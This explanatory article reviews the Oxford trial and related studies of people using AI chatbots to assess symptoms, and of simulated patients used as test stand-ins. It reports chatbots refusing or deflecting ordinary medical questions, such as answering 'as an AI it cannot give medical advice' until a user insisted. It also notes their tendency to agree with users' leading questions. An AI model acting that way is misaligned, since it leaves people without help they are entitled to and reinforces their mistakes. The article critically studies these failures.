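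Bean and colleagues also simplified the models' task by asking for the disposition and the conditions in separate prompts, because the models were less likely to stick to the five disposition options when they had to answer both questions at once. For the disposition, a model on its own therefore answered a single multiple-choice question and had to pick one of the options.

A chatbot does not have to give an answer in a conversation. Amelung and colleagues reprint a chat in which a person who has been vomiting asks twice whether they need to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replies that it could not find the information. In another chat, a new mother with symptoms of anemia begins by asking for urgent medical help. The chatbot answers that as an AI it cannot give medical advice, and she has to insist before it discusses her symptoms. Amelung and colleagues selected twelve of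 the longest conversations from two scenarios, so these examples do not show how often this happened. But when it did, the person missed an answer that the model might well have given to a direct question, and it would be unfair to blame the person for that.

The number of model responses can also make the results look more precise than they are. Each model produced 600 responses, 60 for each of ten scenarios. This repetition shows how consistently a model answers those ten scenarios but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. A model that was always right on six scenarios and always wrong on four would score 60%. Adding an eleventh scenario that it always got wrong or always got right would change its score to 55% or 64%.

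Disposition is easier to compare than conditions because people and models could each give only one answer, and Bean and colleagues scored both the same way. GPT-4o alone was at least 20 points more accurate than the people using it, and Command R+ at least 11 points (*P* < 0.001 for both). With these two models, a useful answer was available but often did not reach the person's final decision. For Llama 3, the gap was between 4 and 5 points and was not statistically significant.

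These scores also show that the models' own advice was limited. A person who followed GPT-4o's answers exactly would have gone to the wrong place about one time in three, and one who followed Llama 3's would have done so slightly more than half the time. For this decision, both the models and their conversations with people needed to improve. The models came closer to giving nearly perfect advice that people failed to use when the task was to identify conditions, though the scoring for that task makes the models look better than they were.

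It is hard to tell how much higher the disposition scores could reasonably have been, because the trial includes no score from a doctor seeing the scenarios for the first time. Such a doctor would presumably score above 64.7%, since the authors thought the answers unambiguous, but probably somewhat below 100%.

### Confidence and recommendations

Participants rated their confidence in each judgment of urgency. They tended to be more confident when they were right (*P* < 0.0001), so they had at least some sense of when they might be mistaken. The GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups were about as confident as the control group, and the Command R+ group was less confident (*P* = 0.002), although its choices of care were no less accurate. It is mildly reassuring that using a chatbot did not raise confidence, because a chatbot that made people more confident without making them more accurate could discourage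 them from seeking a second opinion.

The survey after the task also asked whether people would recommend LLMs to friends and family, both for medical purposes and in general. Bean and colleagues report that the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend them for both (*P* < 0.0001 in each case). The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups did not differ significantly from the control group on either question. Using GPT-4o for a few minutes thus seems to have improved people's opinion of chatbots as a source of medical help, although it had not improved their choice of care and they named relevant conditions less often than the control group.

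Participants did not know which model they had, so GPT-4o's reputation cannot explain this, but the manner of its replies might. When Amelung and colleagues had experts rate four conversations with each model, only GPT-4o received a positive rating for non-hostility in all four. A chatbot could lose that rating by ignoring an obvious question or repeatedly sending the person elsewhere for help, so the rating partly reflects how readily the chatbot answered. Four conversations are far too few to establish the connection, but it would make sense for people to recommend a chatbot that replied politely and to the point. Participants could not know how they would have done with a search engine instead, so they could not have noticed that GPT-4o had not helped them choose better.

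## How the conversations between participants and chatbots went wrong

The chatbot might never mention a relevant condition, or the participant might leave a condition it had mentioned out of the final answer. Bean and colleagues measured how often each happened by searching the 1,800 conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had named.

### From the scenario to the final answer

GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, each with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The average was about 69%. Out of 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95 when working alone, they named one to the participant in 69, and the participant wrote one down in 34.

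The larger loss came when participants gave their final answers. In about half of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's answer didn't include one. The true share is probably a little higher, because some participants must have thought of a relevant condition on their own. Command R+ named relevant conditions most often, though its lead could be due to chance, but its users named the fewest in their answers.

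Bean and colleagues counted mentions by having GPT-4o list every medical condition in the chatbots' replies, including those that came up only in passing. In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reprint, the chatbot tells a person who has been vomiting to see a doctor to rule out infections, acid reflux and stomach ulcers. All three would count as mentions. The 69% is therefore a high estimate of how often people received a suggestion they could use.

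The drop from 95% to 69% also has more than one cause. Bean and colleagues attribute it to participants leaving out information about the scenario, and the transcripts show that this happened. But the scoring favored long lists of conditions, and in conversation the models named only 2.21 on average. Some of the drop might have occurred even if every participant had reported every symptom.

Of the conditions that the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that people listed in their answers, 38.7% were. If participants had picked names at random from the chatbots' suggestions, about 34% would have been relevant, so their own judgment improved on chance by less than 5 points. They also listed fewer conditions than the chatbots did, 1.33 on average. Picking that many at random would have given them

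1.33 × 0.340 ≈ 0.45

relevant conditions per answer. The actual averages in the three chatbot groups were between about 0.39 and 0.48. People therefore lost roughly as many relevant conditions as they would have by shortening the list blindly.

The chatbots gave people more correct information than participants' final answers suggest. The trial's scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, so a participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored much higher, at about 69%, compared with 47% for the control group. That participant still would not have known which of the conditions to act on.

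The count doesn't show why a participant left a condition out. They may have rejected it, forgotten it or never noticed it. It therefore doesn't establish the claim in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, that by the end of the chat people no longer considered the right diagnosis a real possibility. Bean and colleagues give no matching figure for how often the chatbots recommended the right level of care, so it is unclear whether people who chose the wrong care had received bad advice or ignored good advice.

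### Thirty conversations read closely

To see why information got lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. They noted whether the participant's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the whole conversation did, how accurate the chatbot's suggestions were, and whether the participant followed them.

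In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, but in the other 9 they did not. The remaining 14 participants gave enough information at the start, so omissions cannot explain everything that went wrong.

The chatbots also made several kinds of mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added incorrect ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused its answer on a single term that had little to do with the problem: "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. Patients often mention irrelevant details, so a medical chatbot needs to be able to disregard them. In another conversation, the chatbot gave part of a US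 phone number and also advised calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

Some participants asked questions that limited what the chatbot could usefully answer, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which prompts a reply about stress. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant deliberately held back some symptoms and later used them to check the chatbot's suggestions. This is a sensible way to test a source, but it gave the chatbot less information.

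Thirty conversations are enough to show that these failures occur, but too few to show how common they are. Sixteen of the 30 opening messages were incomplete (53%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 70%. For an error that occurred in two conversations, the interval runs from about 2% to 21%. An error that affects one conversation in twenty would have about a one-in-five chance of not appearing in the sample. The sample also has only one conversation for each combination of model and scenario, so it cannot show whether one model or scenario caused more trouble than another. And a crucial detail missing from a message is easier to notice if you already know the diagnosis.

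The Star reports that mistakes appeared to result from user error about half the time. This seems to misread the finding that 16 of 30 conversations began with incomplete information. Bean and colleagues do not report how many of those 16 ended in a wrong answer, and nearly half of the 16 participants later gave more information.

### Gallstones, a brain hemorrhage and a kidney stone

Bean and colleagues published several conversations in full. In one, a participant given the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway meal. According to VentureBeat, Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

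Bean and colleagues point out that the message omits the location, severity and frequency of the pain. It does call the pain severe, but that can mean many things. Another participant, apparently given the same scenario, described being curled up in pain. Gallstones typically cause attacks of pain in the upper abdomen, often on the right side and after a fatty meal. The takeaway meal was therefore a clue, but without the other details it pointed just as well to indigestion. Command R+'s reply was reasonable given the message, but it should have included a question about where the pain was.

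In the best-known example, two participants with the student's headache scenario used GPT-4o. One wrote of "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, water and painkillers. The other wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", had a stiff neck, and could not concentrate or stand the light. They asked what to do, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room because the symptoms could indicate meningitis or a brain hemorrhage.

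Only the second participant said that the headache came on suddenly, as Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts. A severe headache that peaks within seconds or minutes is the classic sign of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, while a migraine usually builds up more slowly. The second message would also have alarmed a doctor more, so the change in GPT-4o's advice was not arbitrary. Bean and colleagues nevertheless present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistency, in which very similar messages received opposite advice. Adam Mahdi told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that nobody knows why such subtle changes had such a large effect.

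The first reply was still dangerously wrong. Headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis whether or not it begins suddenly, and GPT-4o's second reply listed a stiff neck and light sensitivity among the reasons for concern. GPT-4o could at least have asked the first participant how the headache began, but it answered as if a symptom the participant had not mentioned was absent.

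Chance may also have contributed, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random and can reply differently to identical messages. The two messages differed in more than the word "suddenly", too. Only one person called the headache the worst ever, reported trouble concentrating and asked what action to take. A single reply to each message is not enough to separate these possibilities. Researchers could do so by sending each message to the model many times and then changing one phrase at a time.

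In a third case, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. People without medical training can sometimes correct a chatbot, and this is probably easiest when it has misunderstood their symptoms, because they know what those symptoms are. The participant who accepted indigestion had no sign that the chatbot was wrong, because indigestion fitted everything in the message.

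### Why people leave things out

The user experience specialist Nathalie Volkheimer told VentureBeat that patients may omit information because they do not know it is relevant or are embarrassed. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, asking 15 people to think aloud while they consulted GPT-4o about imagined problems such as migraines, insomnia and high blood pressure.

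Nine of the 15 had trouble deciding how to begin or what to include. One wondered whether to start with some symptoms or "give my entire medical history". Eleven found it hard to describe bodily sensations in a way the chatbot would understand. One woman said she might ordinarily just call a feeling in her throat uncomfortable, but with the chatbot she had to think of all the other words that might describe it. Four of the five participants over 65 prepared their messages by recalling what their doctors usually asked, such as when a symptom began and how bad it was.

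Other omissions were deliberate. Four participants gave no personal details and asked general questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain. Five tested the chatbot before trusting it with more information, much like the person in the Oxford trial who held symptoms back.

Six of the 15 realized partway through that they had forgotten something. Most of them found that adding it late rarely changed the explanation the chatbot had already given, and four people started over. But in the conversation about vomiting that Amelung and colleagues reprint, the chatbot first calls the symptoms likely to be short-lived, then calls them a cause for concern once the person adds that the pain has lasted for months and that they vomited twice in the past week.

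Ramesh and colleagues chose 15 participants to differ in age, education and experience with AI. Such a group can reveal a range of difficulties, but the number of participants who had each difficulty is not an estimate of how common it is among the public.

The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes a larger experiment that tested whether people write less for a machine. The researchers led 500 participants to believe that either a chatbot or a doctor would read their reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Reports for a chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency and averaged 228.7 characters, compared with 255.6 for a doctor. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so it is not just a product of role-play.

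A difference of 27 characters is only about five words, but that is enough to leave out a detail such as "it came on suddenly". The researchers suspect that people give an AI fewer details because they expect it to match them to standard patterns and ignore what is particular to them. Nobody replied to the reports, so the experiment does not show how much of the missing information a few follow-up questions would have recovered.

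Real conversations with chatbots often have no follow-up either. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, extracted about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two large public collections of chats. In 55% of them, the person sent only one message. The average message was 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words. If a chatbot gives its advice first and asks its questions afterward, many of these people will never answer them.

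Many of the 55% wanted a fact, such as what a vasectomy is, and may have needed only one answer, so they did not necessarily abandon a consultation. The collections also have biases. Some questions may have come from students or researchers, and people who knew their chats would become public may have said less about themselves. Still, the real conversations show the same pattern as the Oxford transcripts. One person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

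### Whether the chatbot should have asked

A chatbot can ask for a detail that the user omits, so a missing detail is often both the user's error and the chatbot's. In medicine, getting these details is mostly the doctor's responsibility. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history, before any examination or test. This diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases.

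A doctor writing in BMJ Future Health (2026) objects to Bean and colleagues' phrase "why humans fail when interacting with LLM-based tools" and questions whether the human is the one who fails. Patients usually bring symptoms that suggest several possible conditions, and sorting through them is part of the doctor's work. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, does not seem to disagree. In a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, he said that the burden of asking the perfect question should not necessarily fall on users, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

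The chatbots in the trial were poor at structuring conversations, which means organizing them, obtaining the essential information and explaining things in a way that suits the patient. Amelung and colleagues had two experts rate their twelve conversations for structuring. The experts did not know which model was in each conversation or whether the participant had chosen the right care. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3 got a positive rating, and Amelung and colleagues rarely saw any of the models ask well-aimed questions.

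Even when a chatbot asked questions, they could be the wrong ones. One asked the person who had mentioned only a pain in the tummy whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or had been feeling stressed. Both questions were about harmless causes, and the answers would not have distinguished gallstones from indigestion. When the person then described bad pain after big meals, the chatbot suggested overeating and indigestion, and asked about smaller meals and walks.

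These twelve conversations were among the longest for their scenarios. They may have been unusually muddled, because people who get a clear answer to their first question can stop there. Amelung and colleagues also compared the chatbots with an ideal of good communication rather than with real doctors, who often fall short of it too.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most tests miss this stage because they begin after somebody has clearly described the patient's problem. They call the distance between a vague first complaint and a usable description the "preformulation gap". To examine it, they wrote four cases that start with a few misspelled words. In one, a patient who is throwing up suspects food poisoning. It emerges only later that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely,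 which suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

In July 2026 Hua and colleagues tried the cases on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all much newer than those in the Oxford trial. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 replies included at least three useful questions, but several replies put advice and questions in the same message. A patient who feels ill and stops reading at the reassuring part would miss the questions.

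The models had the relevant medical knowledge, since all three identified the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. They also responded cautiously from the start when the patient's first words were "chest hurt". The problem arose mainly when a patient with a serious illness began with a complaint that sounded harmless. Similarly, GPT-4o responded urgently to the "worst headache ever" but reassuringly to a "terrible" one.

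Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask the most important questions before giving any advice. None of the 12 first replies then gave home-care advice too early, but the models still did not reliably ask the right questions. One simulated patient revealed facts only in response to questions. Before the script disclosed the skipped insulin, the diabetes came to light in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. Four cases, with one run per model and condition, are too few to compare the two conditions, but in these runs a chatbot could ask questions first and still miss the decisive fact. Google has gone further and built chatbots that lead the whole interview.

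### Choosing among the suggestions

Better questions would mainly reduce the first loss, in which the chatbot never names a relevant condition. People also lost conditions that the chatbot had already named, and one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reprint shows how easily this can happen. The chatbot first tells a new mother who is exhausted and short of breath about angina and heart attacks. She then says that she almost fainted and that a friend thinks she looks pale, and asks for all the conditions that could explain her symptoms. The chatbot lists dehydration, heat exhaustion, anemia and low blood sugar.

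Anemia is the relevant condition, so Bean and colleagues count this as a conversation in which the chatbot named one. But the chatbot lists anemia third of four, without saying which condition is most likely or connecting any of them to her pallor, a common sign of anemia. A person without medical knowledge has little reason to choose anemia over dehydration. When she asks whether her situation is urgent, the chatbot replies that answering would require a comprehensive understanding of her symptoms and medical history, and suggests she contact her healthcare provider or visit an urgent care clinic.

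People who cannot judge a reply's content may judge it by its form. Eight of the 15 people whom Ramesh and colleagues observed were unsure what to make of long replies that did not indicate which points mattered most. Five concentrated on bold headings or highlighted phrases, and four skipped to the summary at the end. One said she could start with the first cause on the list "and then convince myself that that's what it is". Six checked whether the reply repeated the details they had given, which is a good test of whether the chatbot registered their symptoms but not of whether the reply was correct.

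A person who already favors an explanation may also steer the chatbot toward it. Paruchuri and colleagues found leading questions, such as whether a particular drug will work for a particular condition, in about 23% of the messages that asked about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and agreed that 18 were about an inappropriate treatment. LLMs tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, so such questions can reinforce a mistake.

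Bean and colleagues also suggest that people might drop a correct suggestion because even occasional errors can lead users to disregard a chatbot's advice. Someone who had just received an Australian emergency number might reasonably do so. Others may have considered several conditions but written down only the main one. This would make the loss of correct suggestions look larger than it was, though it would not explain why the control group did better.

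Judging by the numbers, choosing among the chatbot's suggestions was probably the larger problem, though the transcripts give clearer examples of missing information. The two are hard to separate because missing information makes the choice harder. A chatbot that is told only that someone has stomach pain has to offer several possibilities and leave the person to choose. If it were also told where the pain was and how often it came, it could offer fewer and give reasons for them. An experiment could separate the two problems by giving the chatbot the whole scenario at the start, so that participants would only have to judge its answer.

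## Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people and almost eight weeks to collect their data. Developers usually rely on tests that don't need human participants, such as exam questions and conversations with simulated patients, which are language models told to play a patient. Bean and colleagues ran both tests on the same three models and ten scenarios to find out whether either would have revealed the problem.

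### Exam questions about the same illnesses

For each scenario, Bean and colleagues selected the MedQA exam questions that mentioned a condition on the doctors' list, 236 in all. Tinnitus had only 6 questions and subarachnoid hemorrhage 10, while pneumonia and anemia had 40 each. Before each question, they gave the model five others with their answers, a standard way to show it the expected format.

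Three models and ten scenarios make 30 pairs. In 26 of them, the model's exam score was higher than the share of its users who chose the right disposition. The exceptions were one scenario with Llama 3 and three with Command R+. In all 30 pairs, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

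These counts mean less than they seem to, because the scores come from different tasks. An exam question has four options, the disposition question has five, and participants had to name conditions without any options. An exam question that mentions gallstones may be about treating them, which has little to do with recognizing them or deciding where to go. Bean and colleagues also found that exam scores and user scores were largely uncorrelated, which is a more serious problem for the exam. If exam scores were 40 points above user scores on every topic, they could still be a useful guide, as long as users did best on the topics where the model did best.

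Small samples could have hidden a modest correlation. A model that gets 8 of 10 questions right scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. On tinnitus, one question changes the score by 17 percentage points. User scores for individual scenarios also have margins of error of up to 13 points.

Finding out whether models that do better on exams are more useful to the public would take many models. The trial had only three, and their users did about equally badly. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a model can pass exam questions on a topic while most of its users go wrong on it, and Bean and colleagues found several.

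### A language model in the patient's role

Simulated patients seem to correct the main weakness of exams, because the model under test has to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o and gave it a scenario and the same two questions. They told it that it was a patient with no medical knowledge, and that it should use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and invent no symptoms. They adapted these instructions from earlier research that they considered the state of the art. GPT-4o then started a conversation with one of the three chatbots and continued until it answered the questions. They ran each of the 30 pairings of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

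The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, each with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Both scores were about 14 points higher than the human control group's, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected chatbots to improve both answers. Real people who used the chatbots did no better than the control group on disposition and did worse on conditions.

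The simulation reproduced part of the loss. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. That rate fell by about 34 points with a simulated patient, compared with about 60 with a human user. Adding a simulated patient did not lower accuracy on disposition, which was 56.3% for the models alone. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge does not remove what it knows. It could still recognize the best suggestion on a chatbot's list, which people found difficult.

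The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairs, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. If each had had an independent 57% chance of being right, this would happen in only about one pair in 250. Repeating the simulation ten times therefore added little information. Real participants with the same scenario wrote very different messages and reached different decisions. A developer cannot use simulations this uniform to estimate how many people will misjudge an emergency.

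### How to read the slopes

A simulation could get the average score wrong and still show which scenarios people find hardest. To check this, Bean and colleagues plotted human users' scores against simulated patients' scores on the ten scenarios for each chatbot, and fitted a straight line. The slope shows how many points the human score rises, on average, for each one-point rise in the simulated score.

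Suppose the line is

human score = 25 + 0.33 × simulated score.

The line predicts that 25% of people will get a scenario right if no simulated patient does, and 58% if all of them do. With a slope of 1, a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation would mean a 10-point difference among people. With a slope of 0, the prediction would be the same for every scenario, so the simulation would be useless for this purpose.

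| Chatbot | Slope for disposition | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (0.08 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.35 to 0.33) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (0.00 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.46 to 0.12) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (−0.18 to 0.58) | −0.01 (−0.52 to 0.50) |

(The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.)

Bean and colleagues conclude that the simulation only weakly predicted the dispositions people chose and did not predict the conditions they named. Their conclusion about disposition is probably too harsh. Suppose the simulated patients all succeed on five scenarios that 60% of people get right, and all fail on five others that 30% of people get right. The slope of human scores against simulated scores is only 0.3, even though the simulation has perfectly separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones. Simulated scores that are nearly all 0% or 100% will produce a shallow slope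 whenever the human scores are less extreme.

The correlation is a better guide, because it measures how closely the points follow the line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can be worked out from the slope and its margin. With ten points, a 95% margin is about 2.31 standard errors, so GPT-4o's slope of 0.33 ± 0.25 is about 3.0 standard errors above zero. The correlation is then

3.0 / √(3.0² + 8) ≈ 0.73,

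where 8 is the number of points minus two. The same calculation gives about 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. These are respectable figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3, although with only ten scenarios a correlation of 0.73 could easily be as low as 0.2 in reality. The simulation was too optimistic about how many people would choose the right care, but it may have been a fair guide to which scenarios they would find hard.

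For conditions, there is no sign that the simulation predicted the result, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a relationship. With GPT-4o, for example, the true slope for conditions could be as high as 0.33, the same as the estimate for disposition.

### What one simulator can show

Bean and colleagues conclude that safety tests of medical chatbots must include real people. Their simulation supports this, because it suggested a benefit that did not appear when real people used the chatbots. But they tried only one model in the patient's role, with one set of instructions, so other simulations might not fail in the same way.

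Those instructions described a single, cooperative patient. Nothing in them would lead GPT-4o to send one vague line, ask only whether stress could be the cause, or hold back symptoms to test the chatbot, as some participants did. GPT-4o was also instructed to be a patient, but Bean and colleagues compared it with people who were paid £2.25 to pretend to be one, so even a perfect imitation of a worried patient might not have matched them.

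### Making simulated users less helpful

Outside medicine, too, simulated users are easier for chatbots to help than real people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 language models playing customers of an airline or a shop. All used the same AI customer service agent for the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. The simulated customers were also more polite, gave more details at the start and objected less when something went wrong.

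More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct one simulator by telling it how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. They warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. However, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between people and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, so the problem is not confined to customer service.

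Training a simulator on real conversations helps more. Before such training, the simulator in *ChatBench* (2025) could not reproduce human mistakes and got far too many questions right every time, much like the simulated patients in Oxford. The researchers trained it on people's conversations with an AI about 237 questions, and its results on 159 others came closer to those of real users.

But test results can depend on which conversations a simulator learns from. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained simulators on seven public collections of chats and had each one bring the same 100 math problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved 9.6% of them with one simulator and 26.8% with another. A second assistant did about as well as the first with one simulator and 10 points worse with another, so a developer's choice of chats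 could change their conclusion about whether one assistant is better than the other. Suh and Chang used general English-language chats and fairly small models, but the same could happen in medicine, because people who share their chats publicly may describe an illness quite differently from people who don't.

Several teams have tried to build more difficult simulated patients. The company Lumos gives its patients memories and a changing emotional state, which affect what they reveal and withhold. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of the system, criticizes earlier simulated patients for being too cooperative or revealing key facts too early. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated patients who play down their symptoms consult three triage chatbots already in use on WhatsApp.

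*VeriSim* (2026) adds noise that makes simulated patients harder to understand. The noise lowered one large model's score from 84.5 to 69.2 and a much smaller model's from 58.0 to 33.5. Human raters gave the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the results would match those of real patients, because each conversation can look natural by itself even if the simulated patients vary far less than real ones.

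### Patients who volunteer little

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of how current models cope with reticent patients. In it, 20 recent models interviewed simulated patients in 200 medical cases. Each case had several versions of the patient, with the same medical history but different behaviour. One version was familiar with medicine and volunteered information. Another was unfamiliar with medicine, concerned about privacy, short of time and unlikely to volunteer anything. Both started with the same opening message and received the same first reply, so any difference arose later.

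Deng and colleagues scored how much each model covered of what a doctor should cover, and measured the share of the patient's facts that came out. Coverage averaged 7.08 points lower with the reticent patient than with the forthcoming one (95% confidence interval, 6.37 to 7.80), and the share of facts that came out was 15.93 percentage points lower. All 20 models covered less with the reticent patient. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol covered 69% of what a doctor should cover with the forthcoming patient and 27% with the reticent one.

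GPT-6 Sol scored 98.54 out of 100 for meeting the requests that patients expressed, but it gathered only 41% of the information it needed. The best model on this measure, MiniMax M3, reached 62%. Incomplete information, which affected about half of the Oxford conversations at the start, is therefore still a problem for much newer models, at least with simulated patients.

The effect might be larger with real people. The instructions required even reticent simulated patients to answer a direct question if they had the information, whereas a real patient may misunderstand or evade it. The reticent patients also visibly showed their assigned traits in only about a third of the situations that called for them, so they were less reticent than intended. On the other hand, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played most of the patients and did most of the grading, so the results could partly reflect that model's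 tendencies. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish that the simulated users behave like people. The study also scored the model's interview, not the patient's decision, so its figures cannot be compared with assisted accuracy in the Oxford trial.

Checking a simulated patient against real ones is difficult because medical conversations are private. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) therefore compares language models with human actors who play patients for medical training, and acknowledges that actors are an imperfect standard. The 1,800 conversations that Bean and colleagues published offer another standard, since they come from untrained members of the public and include their final decisions. Researchers could train a simulator on some of the scenarios and test it on the rest, though there are only ten to divide.

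Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For a medical chatbot, the test with people would also need a control group, because a ranking does not show whether any chatbot is better than a web search.

### Whether a test measures what it claims to

In Bean and colleagues' press release, Adam Mahdi connects the trial to his group's earlier work on construct validity. A construct is a quality that can't be measured directly, such as intelligence or medical competence. Researchers have to use a task as a stand-in, and construct validity is how well the score on that task supports claims about the quality itself.

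In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Some of these judgments are debatable, since two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without presenting them at a conference. But the percentages are low enough that moderate errors would not change the overall conclusion.

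Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend, among other things, that developers define what they want to measure, choose representative tasks, study the errors and explain why the score matters outside the test. They also advise caution in reusing material written for another purpose, as 38.2% of the benchmarks did by drawing on human exams or other existing sources. MedQA, for example, uses questions from written medical exams, but medical schools also hire actors to play patients and have examiners score how students interview them, as Fajardo and colleagues describe. Testing a model only on the written exam leaves out the part of the assessment that most resembles a conversation with a patient.

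Mahdi says that many evaluations don't measure what they are supposed to measure. With MedQA, the problem is less the test than the conclusions people draw from it. If MedQA measured how well a chatbot helps the public, and not only medical knowledge, a chatbot's scores on it should rise and fall with the scores of the chatbot's users. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this property convergent validity. Bean and colleagues found little sign of it in their ten scenarios.

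The Oxford trial was also an indirect test, because its participants judged invented cases. Only studies of people with real symptoms can show how well choices about invented cases predict choices about real ones.

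## Other randomized trials of people looking up symptoms with AI

Few researchers have tested what members of the public decide about symptoms after consulting a chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, covers 138 articles on chatbots for patients or the public, only 10 of which concern assessing symptoms or managing them at home. Even among articles on looking up health information, the most common topic, most report ratings of the chatbots' answers or people's opinions, and few report what people do.

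The trial most similar to Oxford's took place in Germany in March 2024, five months before Bean and colleagues began collecting data. It compared ChatGPT with an older kind of tool, the symptom checker.

### How a symptom checker works

A symptom checker is an app or website that suggests possible causes and a level of care after a person answers questions about their symptoms. The NHS launched one, NHS 111 online, in 2017. Users mostly choose from answers on the screen, and the next question depends on their earlier answers. Some symptom checkers follow fixed rules, while others calculate probabilities.

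Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, describe Symptomate, which calculates probabilities from a database of more than 900 diseases and 1,800 symptoms. It estimates how likely each disease is, asks the most informative question, and revises its estimates using Bayes' rule. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1% of people with a bad headache have bleeding around the brain, and that the headache began suddenly for 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. If a user says that the headache began suddenly, the probability of bleeding rises to

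(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. If the user says that it did not, the probability falls to about 0.2%.

In a chat, a user may not say whether a headache began suddenly. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o replied to one such user as if it had not. A symptom checker avoids this mistake when it asks the question, but users cannot tell it anything that its questions and menus don't cover.

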